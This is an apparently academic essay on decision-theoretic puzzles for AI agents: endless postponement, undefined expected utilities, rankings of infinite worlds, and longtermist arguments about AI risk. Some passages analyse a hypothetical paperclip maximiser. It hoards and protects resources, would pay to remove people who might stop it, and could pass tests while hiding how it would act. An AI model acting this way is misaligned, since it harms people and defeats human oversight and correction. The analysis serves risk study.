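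If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, Satan's argument fails. Each piece is worth taking whatever else she takes, but it doesn't follow that she should take every piece. That inference is valid when there are finitely many options. For example, if your green trousers improve every outfit and you have finitely many outfits, one outfit is best, and it must include the green trousers. Eve has no best selection of pieces, so she should take some large finite number.

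The case is harder if Eve decides one piece at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes them all in an hour. If she can bind herself to take the first million pieces and no more, she keeps the Garden. Intending to stop isn't enough, because after the millionth piece she has the same reason to take the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if her present choices have no influence on her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece, and so she loses the Garden.

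To make this easier to believe, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides whether to recommend taking one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. If he thinks the others reason the same way, refusing his piece would be evidence that they refuse theirs. Some decision theorists count that as a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues don't, because refusing doesn't cause the others to refuse. Copies of an AI around stars too far apart to exchange signals could face a similar problem.

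They conclude that Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she reasons badly. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that people can drain money from agents like Eve, much as they can from agents with circular preferences, although her preferences have no obvious defect.

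For someone designing an AI, it matters more whether binding would work. A commitment with any fixed failure rate will eventually break if it is tested endlessly. Suppose Eve has bound herself to stop, but at each later piece there is an independent one-in-ten-million chance that she takes it anyway. If there are infinitely many pieces, the probability that she takes infinitely many of them is 1.

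### Growth that never gets spent

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and its resources double every period it leaves them invested. It starts with enough for one paperclip. If it converts everything after $t$ periods, it gets $2^t$ paperclips, and if it never converts, it gets none. Waiting one more period always doubles the result, so an AI that always chooses the better of converting now and converting one period later never makes a paperclip. It wouldn't convert part of its stock either, since each unit would become two if left invested for another period.

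It might seem that the AI would stop waiting if it could lose everything. Let $h$ be the chance of that in each period. The expected number of paperclips from waiting until time $t$ is

$$(1-h)^t \, 2^t = \big[2(1-h)\big]^t,$$

which grows with $t$ whenever $2(1-h) > 1$, that is, whenever $h$ is below one half. At $h = 0.4$, the AI has only a 0.6% chance of keeping its stock for ten periods, but the expected number of paperclips after ten periods is 6.2, so it still waits. Each extra period of waiting looks like an improvement, yet an AI that waits forever is certain to lose everything.

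*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but takes a fixed amount of utility to maintain. If the agent treats the future as endless, it never draws on the reservoir and gives up utility forever to maintain it, so it ends up worse off than if it had never had one.

A ceiling on utility doesn't always solve the problem. In Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), an agent gets a single reward of $(k-1)/k$ if it first takes a certain action at step $k$. The reward rises with $k$ but never reaches 1, so an agent that will live for $m$ steps waits until step $m$, and the corresponding immortal agent never acts and gets nothing. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter imagines an agent that can earn $l$ days of holiday by working for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row. If it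 lives for 110 days, it works for 10 and takes 100 off, but if it is immortal, it works forever.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, rule out such cases by requiring utility to be *continuous*, which guarantees that an optimal plan exists. Continuity means that if two histories are the same for long enough, their utilities must be close. Hutter's first example violates this condition because waiting forever and acting after a million steps look identical for a million steps, but the first has utility 0 and the second nearly 1. However, because their agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, continuity also implies that utility has a ceiling, so the condition excludes the linear paperclip maker.

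Designers could instead change how the AI plans. The table shows when different agents would spend their resources in the doubling example if the risk of losing everything is 1% per period.

| Agent | Spends its resources after |
|---|---|
| Satiable, $\min(x/10,\,1)$ | 4 periods |
| Bounded, $x/(x+10)$ | 9 periods |
| Linear, stops once it has a million units | 20 periods |
| Linear, with a deadline at period 100 | 100 periods |
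| Linear, discounts the future by 10% per period | never |
| Linear, discounts the future by 50% per period | no delay |
| Linear, always looks 10 periods ahead | never |

The bounded agent stops only because of the risk, and without it would wait forever, like the owner of the wine. Diminishing returns without a ceiling don't guarantee that an agent will stop, even when there is some risk, since an agent with the utility function $\sqrt{x}$ keeps waiting unless the risk is above 29%.

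The agent in the last row looks only ten periods ahead, but its deadline keeps moving. At every step it plans to spend everything at the end of the ten periods, and at the next step it makes a new plan that ends one period later. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent that looks two steps ahead always intends to collect its reward at the next step, and so gets zero reward forever.

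In the same example, an agent that discounts by a constant factor per step eventually stops. It delays for two steps with a factor of 0.9 and for thirty with a factor of 0.999. Discounting works there because the reward can never exceed 1. In the doubling example, the discount has to outpace the growth, so a 10% discount has no effect. A 50% discount makes the AI spend, but it also makes the AI nearly useless for long projects, because anything ten periods away counts for a tenth of a percent of its value.

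The AI could also commit at the start to spending everything at a fixed time. Any such commitment is better than waiting forever, but a later date is always better than an earlier one, so there is no best date to choose, just as there is no largest number to name.

Arntzenius and colleagues point out that an agent in this position should at least consider what it will do later. In their example, a man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven, and he gets the same offer again every evening. He always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. If he expects to accept every later offer, he should refuse this one and collect the days he has earned. But if he expects to refuse tomorrow, one more day in Hell is worth it, and whatever date he expects to stop, he would do better to stay one day longer. So if refusing ends the offers, no prediction about whether or when he will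 stop is stable.

Endless doubling isn't physically possible. If an AI expands at a constant speed through evenly spaced stars, its resources grow with the cube of time. With a constant 1% chance per year of losing everything, the expected value of waiting peaks after about 300 years, and with a yearly chance of one in a million, it peaks after about three million years. So under any constant risk, however small, the AI eventually does better to use its resources than to keep waiting. But if the AI can reduce the risk fast enough to have some chance of surviving forever, the expected value of waiting again grows without limit, and the AI never has a reason to use its resources. This growth must end if the reachable universe is finite, although an AI might still wait a very long time for the universe to cool.

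### Totals that are infinite or undefined

The AI in the doubling example can at least compare any two dates. Some agents can't compare any two plans at all.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, studied an idealised agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could describe. No real computer could run such an agent, but theorists use it as a model of ideal reasoning under uncertainty. He assumed that its utility depends on what it perceives, that a program can compute this utility, and that the utility has no upper bound. He then proved that the expected utility of every plan is either infinite or undefined.

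The proof uses a function that grows extraordinarily fast. List all computer programs in order, and let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs outputs before it halts. No program can compute $B$, and $B(n)$ exceeds any function that a program *can* compute for infinitely many values of $n$. Now consider the hypothesis that the world will run one of these programs and then show the agent something worth at least as much as the number it outputs. The agent's probabilities for such hypotheses can shrink only at a rate that a program could compute, while the payoffs grow as fast as $B$. So infinitely many hypotheses satisfy

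$$p_i \, u_i \ge 1,$$

and the expected utility can't be finite. These imaginary worlds pay out whatever the agent does, so the result applies to every plan.

A Pascal with linear utility could refuse the mugger if his trust fell as fast as the promised payoffs grew. De Blanc's agent can't protect itself this way. It also doesn't need a mugger to face the problem, because it considers every possible environment, including those with enormous payoffs. Experience doesn't help, because whatever the agent has seen so far, some hypotheses predict exactly that, followed by an enormous payoff.

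De Blanc considers several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, or have a utility function that no program can compute. Its utility could also depend on the world instead of its own perceptions. His theorem doesn't cover a machine whose goal is to make real paperclips rather than just to see them, though he thinks the argument might extend to some such goals. The simplest fix is to bound the utility function. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already shown, in a similar setting, that a utility function a program can compute gives finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

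A much simpler game can also leave an agent without an expected utility. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss $n$, the player wins $2^n/n$ when $n$ is odd and loses the same amount when $n$ is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

$$1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \dots$$

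If we add the terms in this order, the total approaches 0.69. If we take two gains for every loss, it approaches 1.04, and if we take two losses for every gain, it approaches 0.35. We can get any total we like by reordering the terms, although the game stays the same. So the game has no expected value, and we can't use expected utility theory to decide whether to pay for a ticket or pay to avoid one. Nover and Hájek reject the replies that one order is the correct one and that decision theory should cover only bounded utilities.

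Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that this could affect every real choice. If there is any chance that someone will one day play a Pasadena game for moral value, the expected value of everything we might do is undefined. Wilkinson grants that we may know that nobody ever will. He relies more on the argument that our evidence about the far future supports a probability distribution for its total value whose expected value is also undefined.

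Wilkinson would strengthen expected value theory rather than give up unbounded value. If someone adds a dollar to every payoff in the Pasadena game, the new game is better by a dollar however the coin lands, so some extensions of the theory rank it higher even though neither game has an expected value. Wilkinson argues that many existing extensions still can't compare the options we really face, but he describes a stronger one that may be able to.

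*Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) reports a result by Terrence Fine that an agent can assign any finite values to the Pasadena and St Petersburg games without violating the standard axioms. Without a stronger theory, an agent could therefore pay a fortune either to play the Pasadena game or to avoid it, and be equally consistent.

### What a program does when the theory gives no answer

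A machine built on a theory that doesn't rank an agent's options may still act. Its code determines what it does, so we have to know the code to predict its behavior.

Truncating the sum is the most likely repair, because no computer can add up infinitely many terms. Suppose an AI must choose between two actions, A and B, and hypothesis $n$ has probability $1/2^n$. If $n$ is odd, A has utility $4^n$ and B has utility 0. If $n$ is even, the utilities are swapped. Hypothesis $n$ therefore adds $2^n$ to the expected utility of one of the actions.

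| Hypotheses considered | Advantage of A over B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A |
| 2 | −2 | B |
| 3 | 6 | A |
| 4 | −10 | B |

The theory gives no answer, because both totals are infinite. The program always gives an answer, but that answer changes each time the program considers one more hypothesis, because the least likely hypothesis on its list always determines the result. Developers who tested this AI on a small computer would learn nothing about which action it would choose on a larger one.

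Ordinary computer arithmetic can have similar effects. A common format for storing numbers has a largest value of about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$ and treats anything above that as infinity. If the paperclip maker in the doubling example used this format, it would prefer waiting to spending for 1,024 periods. After that, it would calculate an infinite value for both options and might choose whichever its code listed first.

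Programmers can also choose a rule for such cases. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines an agent with no time limit by considering longer and longer lifespans and choosing an action that is still best for arbitrarily long ones. Such an action always exists if there are finitely many possible actions, so the agent always does something, but in the holiday example it works forever.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, observed endless postponement in a working program. At each step, the program could take 4 points immediately or start a six-step course that paid 1,000 points at the end. With one form of discounting, in which preferences between two dates can reverse as the dates approach, it planned at every step to take the 4 points once more and start the course at the next step, so it never started.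 It earned 792 points over 200 steps, when it could have earned 33,000. With a constant discount per step, the program followed its plans, although the versions that discounted the future most steeply also earned only 792.

This program put off the larger reward out of impatience, unlike the paperclip maker, which puts off spending because it is so patient. Still, the program shows that an agent can stay busy while postponing something forever, and that its stated plans can be a poor guide to what it will do.

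Most current AI systems learn habits from training rather than explicitly calculating the expected utility of their plans. *Achilles Heels* suggests that several common reinforcement learning methods could still produce agents that fall into postponement traps, because these methods estimate the value of a situation partly from the estimated value of the next one. If expected rewards grow faster than the discount shrinks them, the estimates never converge. But training tasks end, and an agent gets a low score if it never collects its reward. It might therefore learn to collect early, or to collect just before the end. In a task with no end, an agent with the first habit would still collect its reward, while one with the second would keep waiting forever.

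### Would such an agent be harmless?

The doubling example is the clearest reason to doubt that an AI with an unbounded goal and unlimited resources would be too confused to do anything. The AI never makes a paperclip, but it acquires, invests and protects resources, which are the activities treated as dangerous in the argument for AI risk. If it can add 10% to its stock by taking what people use, it will have 10% more at every later date.

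The AI also has a strong reason to deal with anyone who might stop it. Suppose it has a 1% risk of losing everything in each period, and people account for half of that risk. Removing their half would raise its chance of lasting 100 periods from 37% to 61%. If it plans to wait that long, it would give up as much as 40% of its resources to remove that risk. People would therefore be no safer if the AI kept putting off its final goal forever.

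An agent without a best option needn't freeze either. Arntzenius and colleagues compare such an agent to the donkey in a puzzle associated with the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, which is unable to choose between two equally attractive bales of hay. A real donkey would eat one of them. Likewise, an AI for which no number of paperclips is best may settle on a very large number.

The hope is more reasonable for an AI whose expected utilities are all undefined, because designers could program it to do nothing in that case. But they would have to do so deliberately, and the AI would be useless, since by de Blanc's theorem it would never have a defined expected utility to act on. A company whose AI did nothing would probably give it a deadline, a discount rate or a shorter list of hypotheses until it worked. Each of these changes would get the AI to act again, but only some would limit how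 much it would seek.

A rule that makes an AI stop when its calculations break down would also not help in the doubling example, because the calculation never breaks down there. At every step the AI compares two finite numbers, correctly finds that waiting is better, and keeps accumulating.

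## Adding value to a world that already contains infinite value

Suppose the universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, nearly all of them far beyond the reach of a paperclip-making AI. The AI could add only finitely many more, and adding a finite number to an infinite total doesn't increase it.

Bostrom (2011) raised this problem for moral theories in *Infinite Ethics*. On many theories, the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, such as lives or experiences, and people should make that sum as large as possible. Bostrom thinks the real world probably has infinitely many valuable parts. Space appears to be infinite, and among infinitely many planets there would almost certainly be infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, making the total good and the total bad both infinite. A person can do only a finite amount of good or harm, so no act changes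 either total. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis", because the theory then implies that no act is better than any other, and so that preventing a holocaust is no better than causing one.

The simplest example leaves out everything bad. Take an endless row of places, each worth 1, and suppose someone can add one unit to the first place:

- the *plain row*: 1, 1, 1, 1, …
- the *improved row*: 2, 1, 1, 1, …

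Both rows add up to infinity, so a theory that compares totals treats them as equally good.

This problem doesn't arise in a vast but finite world. If a hundred thousand other planets had suffered holocausts of their own, the Holocaust would be a tiny share of all the suffering, but preventing it would still have spared millions of people. Being unsure whether the universe is infinite doesn't solve the problem, because any chance of an infinite total makes the expected total infinite whatever anyone does.

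Putting a ceiling on utility doesn't help either. The bounded function $x/(x+10)$ reaches its limit of 1 when $x$ is infinite, so both rows get the same score. Averaging fails too, because the average of the first $n$ places in the improved row is $(n+1)/n$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and the plain row's average is also 1.

### Better for some and worse for none

The improved row seems better because one place gained and none lost. Under the *Pareto principle*, if two worlds contain the same places or people, and one world is better for some and worse for none, it is better overall. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues that any ranking of infinite worlds should respect this principle. But the principle ranks very few pairs of worlds. For example, it could not rank the two rows if adding a unit to the first place took a hundredth of a unit from the second.

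It also seems that rearranging value shouldn't matter. A world where Alice has 1 and Bob has 2 is as good as one where Alice has 2 and Bob has 1. This principle doesn't rank the plain and improved rows, since no rearrangement of 1s produces a 2. It does apply to a row in which every second place is empty:

$$1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, \dots$$

The second row is the first with one empty place filled, so by Pareto it is better. But each row contains infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can match the 1s in one row with the 1s in the other, and the 0s with the 0s. Each row is therefore a rearrangement of the other, and if rearranging a row doesn't change its value, the two should be equally good. The two principles contradict each other.

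*On infinite ethics* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes a more dramatic case. There is one person for every whole number, positive and negative, and each person's welfare equals their number. If everyone gains one unit, everyone is better off, yet the list of welfare levels is unchanged. Anyone who thinks it never matters who has which welfare level has to be indifferent to this gain, and also to everyone losing a million units.

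Most writers keep Pareto and accept only that rearranging *finitely* many places makes no difference, which is consistent with Pareto. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, weaken Pareto instead. Their version requires one world to rank above another only when it is worse nowhere and better in all but finitely many places. A scoring rule can then ignore every rearrangement, provided the possible levels of value don't include a series that is endless in both directions, like the integers. If the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, their rule counts the places at the lowest level, then at the next lowest, and stops at the first level that has infinitely many. The plain and improved rows both have infinitely many places at level 1, so they get the same score. But 2, 2, 2, … scores higher than 1, 2, 2, …, because it has no places at level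 1 and the other has one. An agent that followed this rule would raise the last badly off place but would have no reason to improve one of infinitely many places at the same level.

### Running totals and growing regions

Economists who study endless futures often use the *overtaking criterion*. It compares running totals, and ranks row $x$ above row $y$ if $x$ is eventually ahead and stays ahead:

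$$x \succ y \quad\text{if there is a } T \text{ such that}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{t} x_i > \sum_{i=1}^{t} y_i \quad\text{for all } t > T.$$

The improved row's running totals are 2, 3, 4, … and the plain row's are 1, 2, 3, …, so the improved row is always ahead by 1 and is therefore better. Unlike Pareto, overtaking can also weigh gains against losses. Bostrom's example is an immortal person whose days are worth either 3, 2, 3, 2, … or 4, 0, 4, 0, …. The second life is better on every odd day, but the first life has the higher running total from the fourth day on.

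Overtaking still leaves some pairs unranked. The running totals of 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, … are 1, −1, 0, repeated forever, so they never stay above or below those of a row of zeros.

A more basic difficulty is that running totals need an order, and people and paperclips, unlike days, have no natural one. In another of Bostrom's examples, a hotel has infinitely many rooms, and two of every three guests are happy. The guests can swap rooms so that only one of every three rooms has a happy guest. Judged by running totals along the corridor, the hotel is then much worse, even though nobody has become any happier or sadder.

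Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, study a rule that doesn't require putting places in order. It adds up the differences between two worlds at each place, and ranks the worlds only if the sum, finite or infinite, is the same in every order. For the improved and plain rows, the differences are 1, 0, 0, 0, …, which add up to 1 in any order, so the rule ranks the improved row as better. For the immortal's two lives, the differences are −1, 2, −1, 2, …, whose sum depends on the order, so the rule doesn't rank them.

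Space has no natural first place, so we can compare the totals inside a growing sphere, an approach the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed in 1997. If we lay the two rows out in space, every sphere large enough to include the improved place contains one more unit in the improved row than in the other. The improved row is therefore better wherever we centre the sphere.

Carlsmith mainly objects that this rule gives weight to distances nobody cares about. He imagines an infinite line of utopian planets that never interact. Suppose someone reduces the distance between neighboring planets from 100 light-years to 99. A sphere with a radius of a million light-years then contains about 200 more utopias, and the increase is greater for larger spheres. Under the rule, this change would outweigh the creation of any finite number of hellish planets, although nobody in the utopias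 would notice it.

We also have to decide whether the places are people or times. Suppose an endless series of people live in a single room, one after another. Each could live 100 happy years, or 1,000 slightly less happy years that make a better life overall. The long lives are better for every person, but the short lives are better at every moment, so Pareto applied to people contradicts Pareto applied to times. Carlsmith favors applying it to people. An AI's goal could depend on either, and its designers might not know which.

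### Infinity plus one

These rankings show which world is better but not by how much, so we can't multiply the difference by a probability. One solution, which Carlsmith credits to the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, is to replace the value at each place with its expected value and then compare the rows. A fifty-fifty chance of adding 3 units to the first place becomes the row 2.5, 1, 1, …, which ranks above the improved row.

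Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, instead gives each world a number. He uses the *hyperreal numbers*, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small ones. One can write each hyperreal as an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and Ord uses the sequence of running totals:

$$1+1+1+\dots = (1, 2, 3, \dots) = \omega, \qquad 2+1+1+\dots = (2, 3, 4, \dots) = \omega + 1.$$

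Here $\omega$ is an infinite number, but it behaves much like an ordinary one, so $\omega + 1$ is greater than $\omega$ and the improved row is better by exactly one unit. A row of 2s is worth $2\omega$, twice as much as the plain row. The fifty-fifty chance of adding 3 units is worth $\omega + 1.5$.

Bostrom considered using the value at each place instead of the running totals. The two rows would then be (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 1, 1, …), which are the same hyperreal because they differ at only one position, so the paralysis would return. Bostrom thanks Ord for the idea of using running totals. Ord says he suggested it in 2004, and that the economist Marcus Pivato independently worked it out in detail in 2008.

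To compare hyperreals, one needs a rule for sequences that keep changing places. If one sequence is larger at all but finitely many positions, it is the larger number. In other cases the answer depends on an *ultrafilter*, which specifies which sets of positions count as "large". For every set of positions, either that set or the set of all remaining positions must count. Consider the sum

$$1 - 2 + 3 - 4 + \dots = (1, -1, 2, -2, 3, -3, \dots).$$

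If the set of odd positions counts as large, the sum is $\omega/2 + 1/2$. If the set of even positions counts as large, the sum is $-\omega/2$. So the same world is infinitely good with one ultrafilter and infinitely bad with another. Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist, but nobody can fully specify one.

Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that the choice of ultrafilter "is underdetermined". Ord acknowledges the problem and treats a claim as definitely true only if it holds for every ultrafilter. By that standard, whether the alternating sum is positive is indeterminate, but adding 7 to one of its terms raises the sum by exactly 7 under every ultrafilter. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that one more unit of value makes an infinite world better. It matters much more for choices that affect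 infinitely many places.

On this cautious reading, the hyperreals rank rows exactly as the overtaking criterion does, but they also measure the difference between rows. They depend on order in the same way. Ord accepts that adding up value across space requires a starting point and that physics doesn't supply one.

In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, Elias Schmied argues that these drawbacks are less arbitrary than they look. If any two collections that we can match one to one are equally large, infinity plus one equals infinity, and paralysis follows. Anyone who rejects that idea of size should expect some rearrangements to change a total, because a rearrangement is a one-to-one matching. A reader replied with a difficult example, comparing 1, −1, 2, −2, … with −1, 1, −2, 2, …. With some ultrafilters the two rows have equal totals, and with others their totals are infinitely far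 apart. Putting a 0 at the start of both rows swaps these results, although an extra place worth nothing shouldn't affect the comparison.

### Why no rule satisfies everyone

Several proofs show that further ingenuity won't remove all of these costs. One of them concerns rules that treat all places alike, in the sense that rearranging both worlds in the same way never changes which is better. This is weaker than requiring that a rearranged world be as good as the original, and it is consistent with Pareto. But a rule that satisfies both principles must leave some pairs of worlds unranked. Goodman and Lederman give a short proof of this result, which they credit to Askell. Three rows are enough to show it:

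| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd row | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Even row | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Reduced odd row | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

Swapping places 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns the odd row into the even row and vice versa. If one were better, the same swap would make the other better, so they are equal if we can rank them at all. Swapping places 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on does the same for the even row and the reduced odd row, so they are also equal if we can rank them. If we could rank both pairs, the odd row would equal the reduced odd row. But by Pareto the odd row is better, since it has an extra 1 and is otherwise the same. So at least one of the first two pairs has no ranking.

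Askell concludes that there is "ubiquitous incomparability" between infinite worlds. Goodman and Lederman show that, with one further condition about mixtures of worlds, their sum of differences ranks as many pairs of worlds as any rule of this kind can, at least when each world contains only finitely many different levels of value.

A complete ranking is possible if we require only that *finite* rearrangements make no difference. But work by William Zame, Luc Lauwers and Ram Sewak Dubey between 2007 and 2011 showed that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking if it also respects Pareto, so no programmer could write one down for an AI to follow. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that a rational agent who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some of them more than others.

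Carlsmith isn't much troubled by the original paralysis. He would count how much welfare an act adds instead of comparing totals, which he sums up as "Size of drop, not size of bucket." He thinks the serious problem is how to choose between worlds that differ in infinitely many places, and that every proposal for doing so has major drawbacks.

For example, we could give the places weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that the plain row is worth 1 and the improved row 1.5. Carlsmith discusses a similar scheme in which places that are simpler to describe count for more. With these weights, one happy place at the front makes up for equal misery in every other place, because the other weights add up to 1/2. Some totals are also still infinite, since a row whose places are worth 2, 4, 8, … has a weighted total of 1 + 1 + 1 + ….

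An agent that leaves some worlds unranked can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose an agent is about to create Carlsmith's world with one person for every whole number, and it pays a dollar to give everyone an extra unit of welfare. Someone then offers it a world with the same welfare levels but entirely different people. If it can't rank that world against either of the others, nothing forbids it from accepting, or from then accepting an offer of the world it started with. If it accepts both offers, it has paid a dollar for its original world.

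Carlsmith favours the growing-regions approach, despite the problem with the planets. Given Ord's paper, Schmied thinks Carlsmith seems too pessimistic. Schmied is right about acts with finitely many effects in an infinite world, because several rules give the same sensible answer about them. But Carlsmith's pessimism still seems justified for choices with infinitely many effects.

### An AI that wants more of something the world never runs out of

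None of these writers applies the rules to a paperclip maker, but doing so is easy. The plain row can represent a universe with infinitely many paperclips, one in each place, and the improved row can represent the same universe after the AI has made one more.

| Rule the AI follows | Improved row compared with plain row | Reason to make one more? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain totals | both infinite | no |
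| Averages | both 1 | no |
| Dubey and Laguzzi's rule | same score | no |
| Pareto | better in one place, worse in none | yes, if it loses none elsewhere |
| Overtaking | ahead by 1 at every step | yes |
| Growing regions | ahead by 1 in every large enough region | yes |
| Sum of differences | 1 | yes |
| Hyperreals | $\omega + 1$ against $\omega$ | yes |

As in the model with infinitely many regions, an AI that judges outcomes only by their total value has no reason to take people's resources or to spare them. A concern for people protects them only if it is separate from that total. Bostrom notes that moral theories with fixed prohibitions, such as a rule against killing, may still give sensible guidance when their maximising part gives none. A paperclip-maximising AI with such a prohibition would not increase the total number of paperclips by breaking it.

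A small change to the AI's decision rule would restore its reason to take resources. Bostrom considers a rule on which an agent first compares the chances of infinite good and infinite bad and, if its options tie, does whatever would be best if the world were finite. Suppose an AI with this rule is almost certain that the universe contains infinitely many paperclips. If its options tied on the infinite possibilities, it would act on the remaining chance that the number is finite, and would have as much reason to take people's metal as if it had never considered an infinite universe. The same is true of an AI that ignored infinite possibilities.

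If an AI compares infinite worlds using overtaking, growing regions, the sum of differences or the hyperreals, a million more paperclips are worth exactly a million units, however many exist elsewhere. If its utility is linear in paperclips, its incentives on Earth are the same as in a finite universe.

If the AI's own reach were infinite, some of these rules would put people in more danger. Suppose it would make 1, 2, 3, … paperclips in successive years forever, and sparing people would delay this by a year, making the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, …. Ord points out that the second total is lower by $\omega$, which is infinite, so a concern for people worth only a finite number of paperclips wouldn't make the AI wait. An AI with proportional concern for people would still wait, because the delay would lose it only an infinitely small share of its total output of $\omega(\omega+1)/2$.

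An infinite number of existing paperclips wouldn't paralyze an AI that cares only about the ones it makes itself, because its own count still goes from 0 to 1 when it makes the first. Bostrom discusses the moral version of this view, on which people should evaluate only the changes they cause. He objects that it fails if there is any chance that their effects are infinite, since the expected value of their acts may then be undefined. The AI would face the same difficulty, but only because its own effects might be infinite.

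If an AI wants to raise the average number of paperclips per place, having infinitely many copies could also restore its incentive to make more. Bostrom suggests that a person in an infinite universe could treat their choice as evidence of what all their exact copies will choose. Suppose the average is 1 and there is one copy of the AI for every million places. If each copy makes one more paperclip, the average rises to 1.000001. An AI that considers only what its own act causes would ignore this increase, but one that also counts what its act is evidence for would have a reason to make the paperclip.

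Carlsmith suggests one way infinite value might make an agent want resources less. A civilisation that could create infinite value, for example by starting new universes, might not do this twice as well with twice as many galaxies. He adds that resources would be useful for such projects, so an agent with this aim might still take people's resources.

Nobody knows which of these rules an AI would follow, and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. Plain totals, overtaking, the sum of differences and the hyperreals all agree when the totals are finite, as they are in any task a developer could set. An AI that would be indifferent in an infinite universe could therefore behave in tests exactly like one that would still want more paperclips. Developers could ask it about infinite rows, but its answers might not match its actions. Human reactions are weak evidence against indifference. Bostrom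 considers a theory refuted if it makes every act equal, and Carlsmith responds to the paralysis by counting what he adds. An AI that reasoned this way about its goals would probably revise its arithmetic and keep making paperclips.

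## The expected-value case for reducing AI risk

People deciding how much to do about AI risk face the same calculation as the paperclip maker, but with lives instead of paperclips. Longtermists multiply a small reduction in the risk by the number of lives that extinction would prevent.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with what humanity loses by settling space late. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about $10^{13}$ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, humanity would lose more than $10^{13}$ potential lives for every second of delay. If computers powered by those stars ran simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about $10^{29}$ lives a second.

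Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

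Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimated how many lives the future could hold. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be $10^{16}$ more lives. If our descendants settle space and run simulated minds, there could be at least $10^{52}$. He proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", under which people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

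Bostrom added that even if the larger estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the probability of catastrophe by one part in $10^{20}$ would be worth $10^{20}$ lives. The forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation* asks how he got this figure. The product is actually $10^{30}$ lives, ten billion times more than he wrote. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, since either number is far larger than anything a rival cause could offer. But if a factor of ten billion makes no difference, the argument depends almost entirely on whether people should multiply in this way.

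Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use smaller numbers in *The case for strong longtermism*. Their main estimate is $10^{24}$ expected future lives. They also try $10^{18}$, which requires only a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system, and $10^{14}$, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. They then estimate how many lives \$100 would save or add.

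| \$100 spent on | If $10^{14}$ lives are at stake | If $10^{18}$ | If $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bed nets against malaria (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only AI safety beats bed nets in every column, but its figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that \$1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk. They acknowledge that no hard data support these numbers. If the risk were 0.001% and \$1 billion removed 0.001% of it, \$100 would save 0.001 lives in the first column, fewer than bed nets would. They consider that combination of estimates unreasonable.

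AI risk also differs from asteroid risk in a way that helps their argument. Some people think it is no loss if future generations never exist. But an AI that took over might fill the galaxy with other AI systems, and if those could suffer or flourish, there would be an enormous population whether or not AI took over. People would then be choosing how well its members live, which matters on nearly every view. However, the value at stake would be the difference between two populated futures, which could be much smaller or larger than the number of human lives lost would suggest.

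### A one-in-a-million cut

The next table shows what it would be worth to lower the chance of extinction by one in a million.

| What extinction would destroy | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive today | 8,000 lives |
| $10^{16}$ future lives | $10^{10}$ lives |
| $10^{24}$ future lives | $10^{18}$ lives |
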